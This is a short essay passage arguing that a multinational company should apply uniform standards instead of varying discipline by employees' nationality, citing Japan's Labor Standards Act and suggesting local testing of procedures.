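It would also be unfair. Two employees who make the same careless click should not face different punishments because one works in Osaka and the other in Chicago, unless the law requires it. Within one country, different treatment may be illegal. Japan's Labor Standards Act, for example, forbids employers from setting different working conditions for staff because of their nationality. It is also unclear whose culture would apply when a Filipino employee in Dublin approves a proposal for a building in Munich.

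A company that treats everyone identically will usually follow the habits of its head office, and may not notice that its apology sounds cold or that its reporting form relies on people criticizing their manager. But it can fix those problems without assuming anything about national character. It can test the form with the staff who will use it, hire local lawyers, and ask the tenant whether they most want money, repairs or an explanation.
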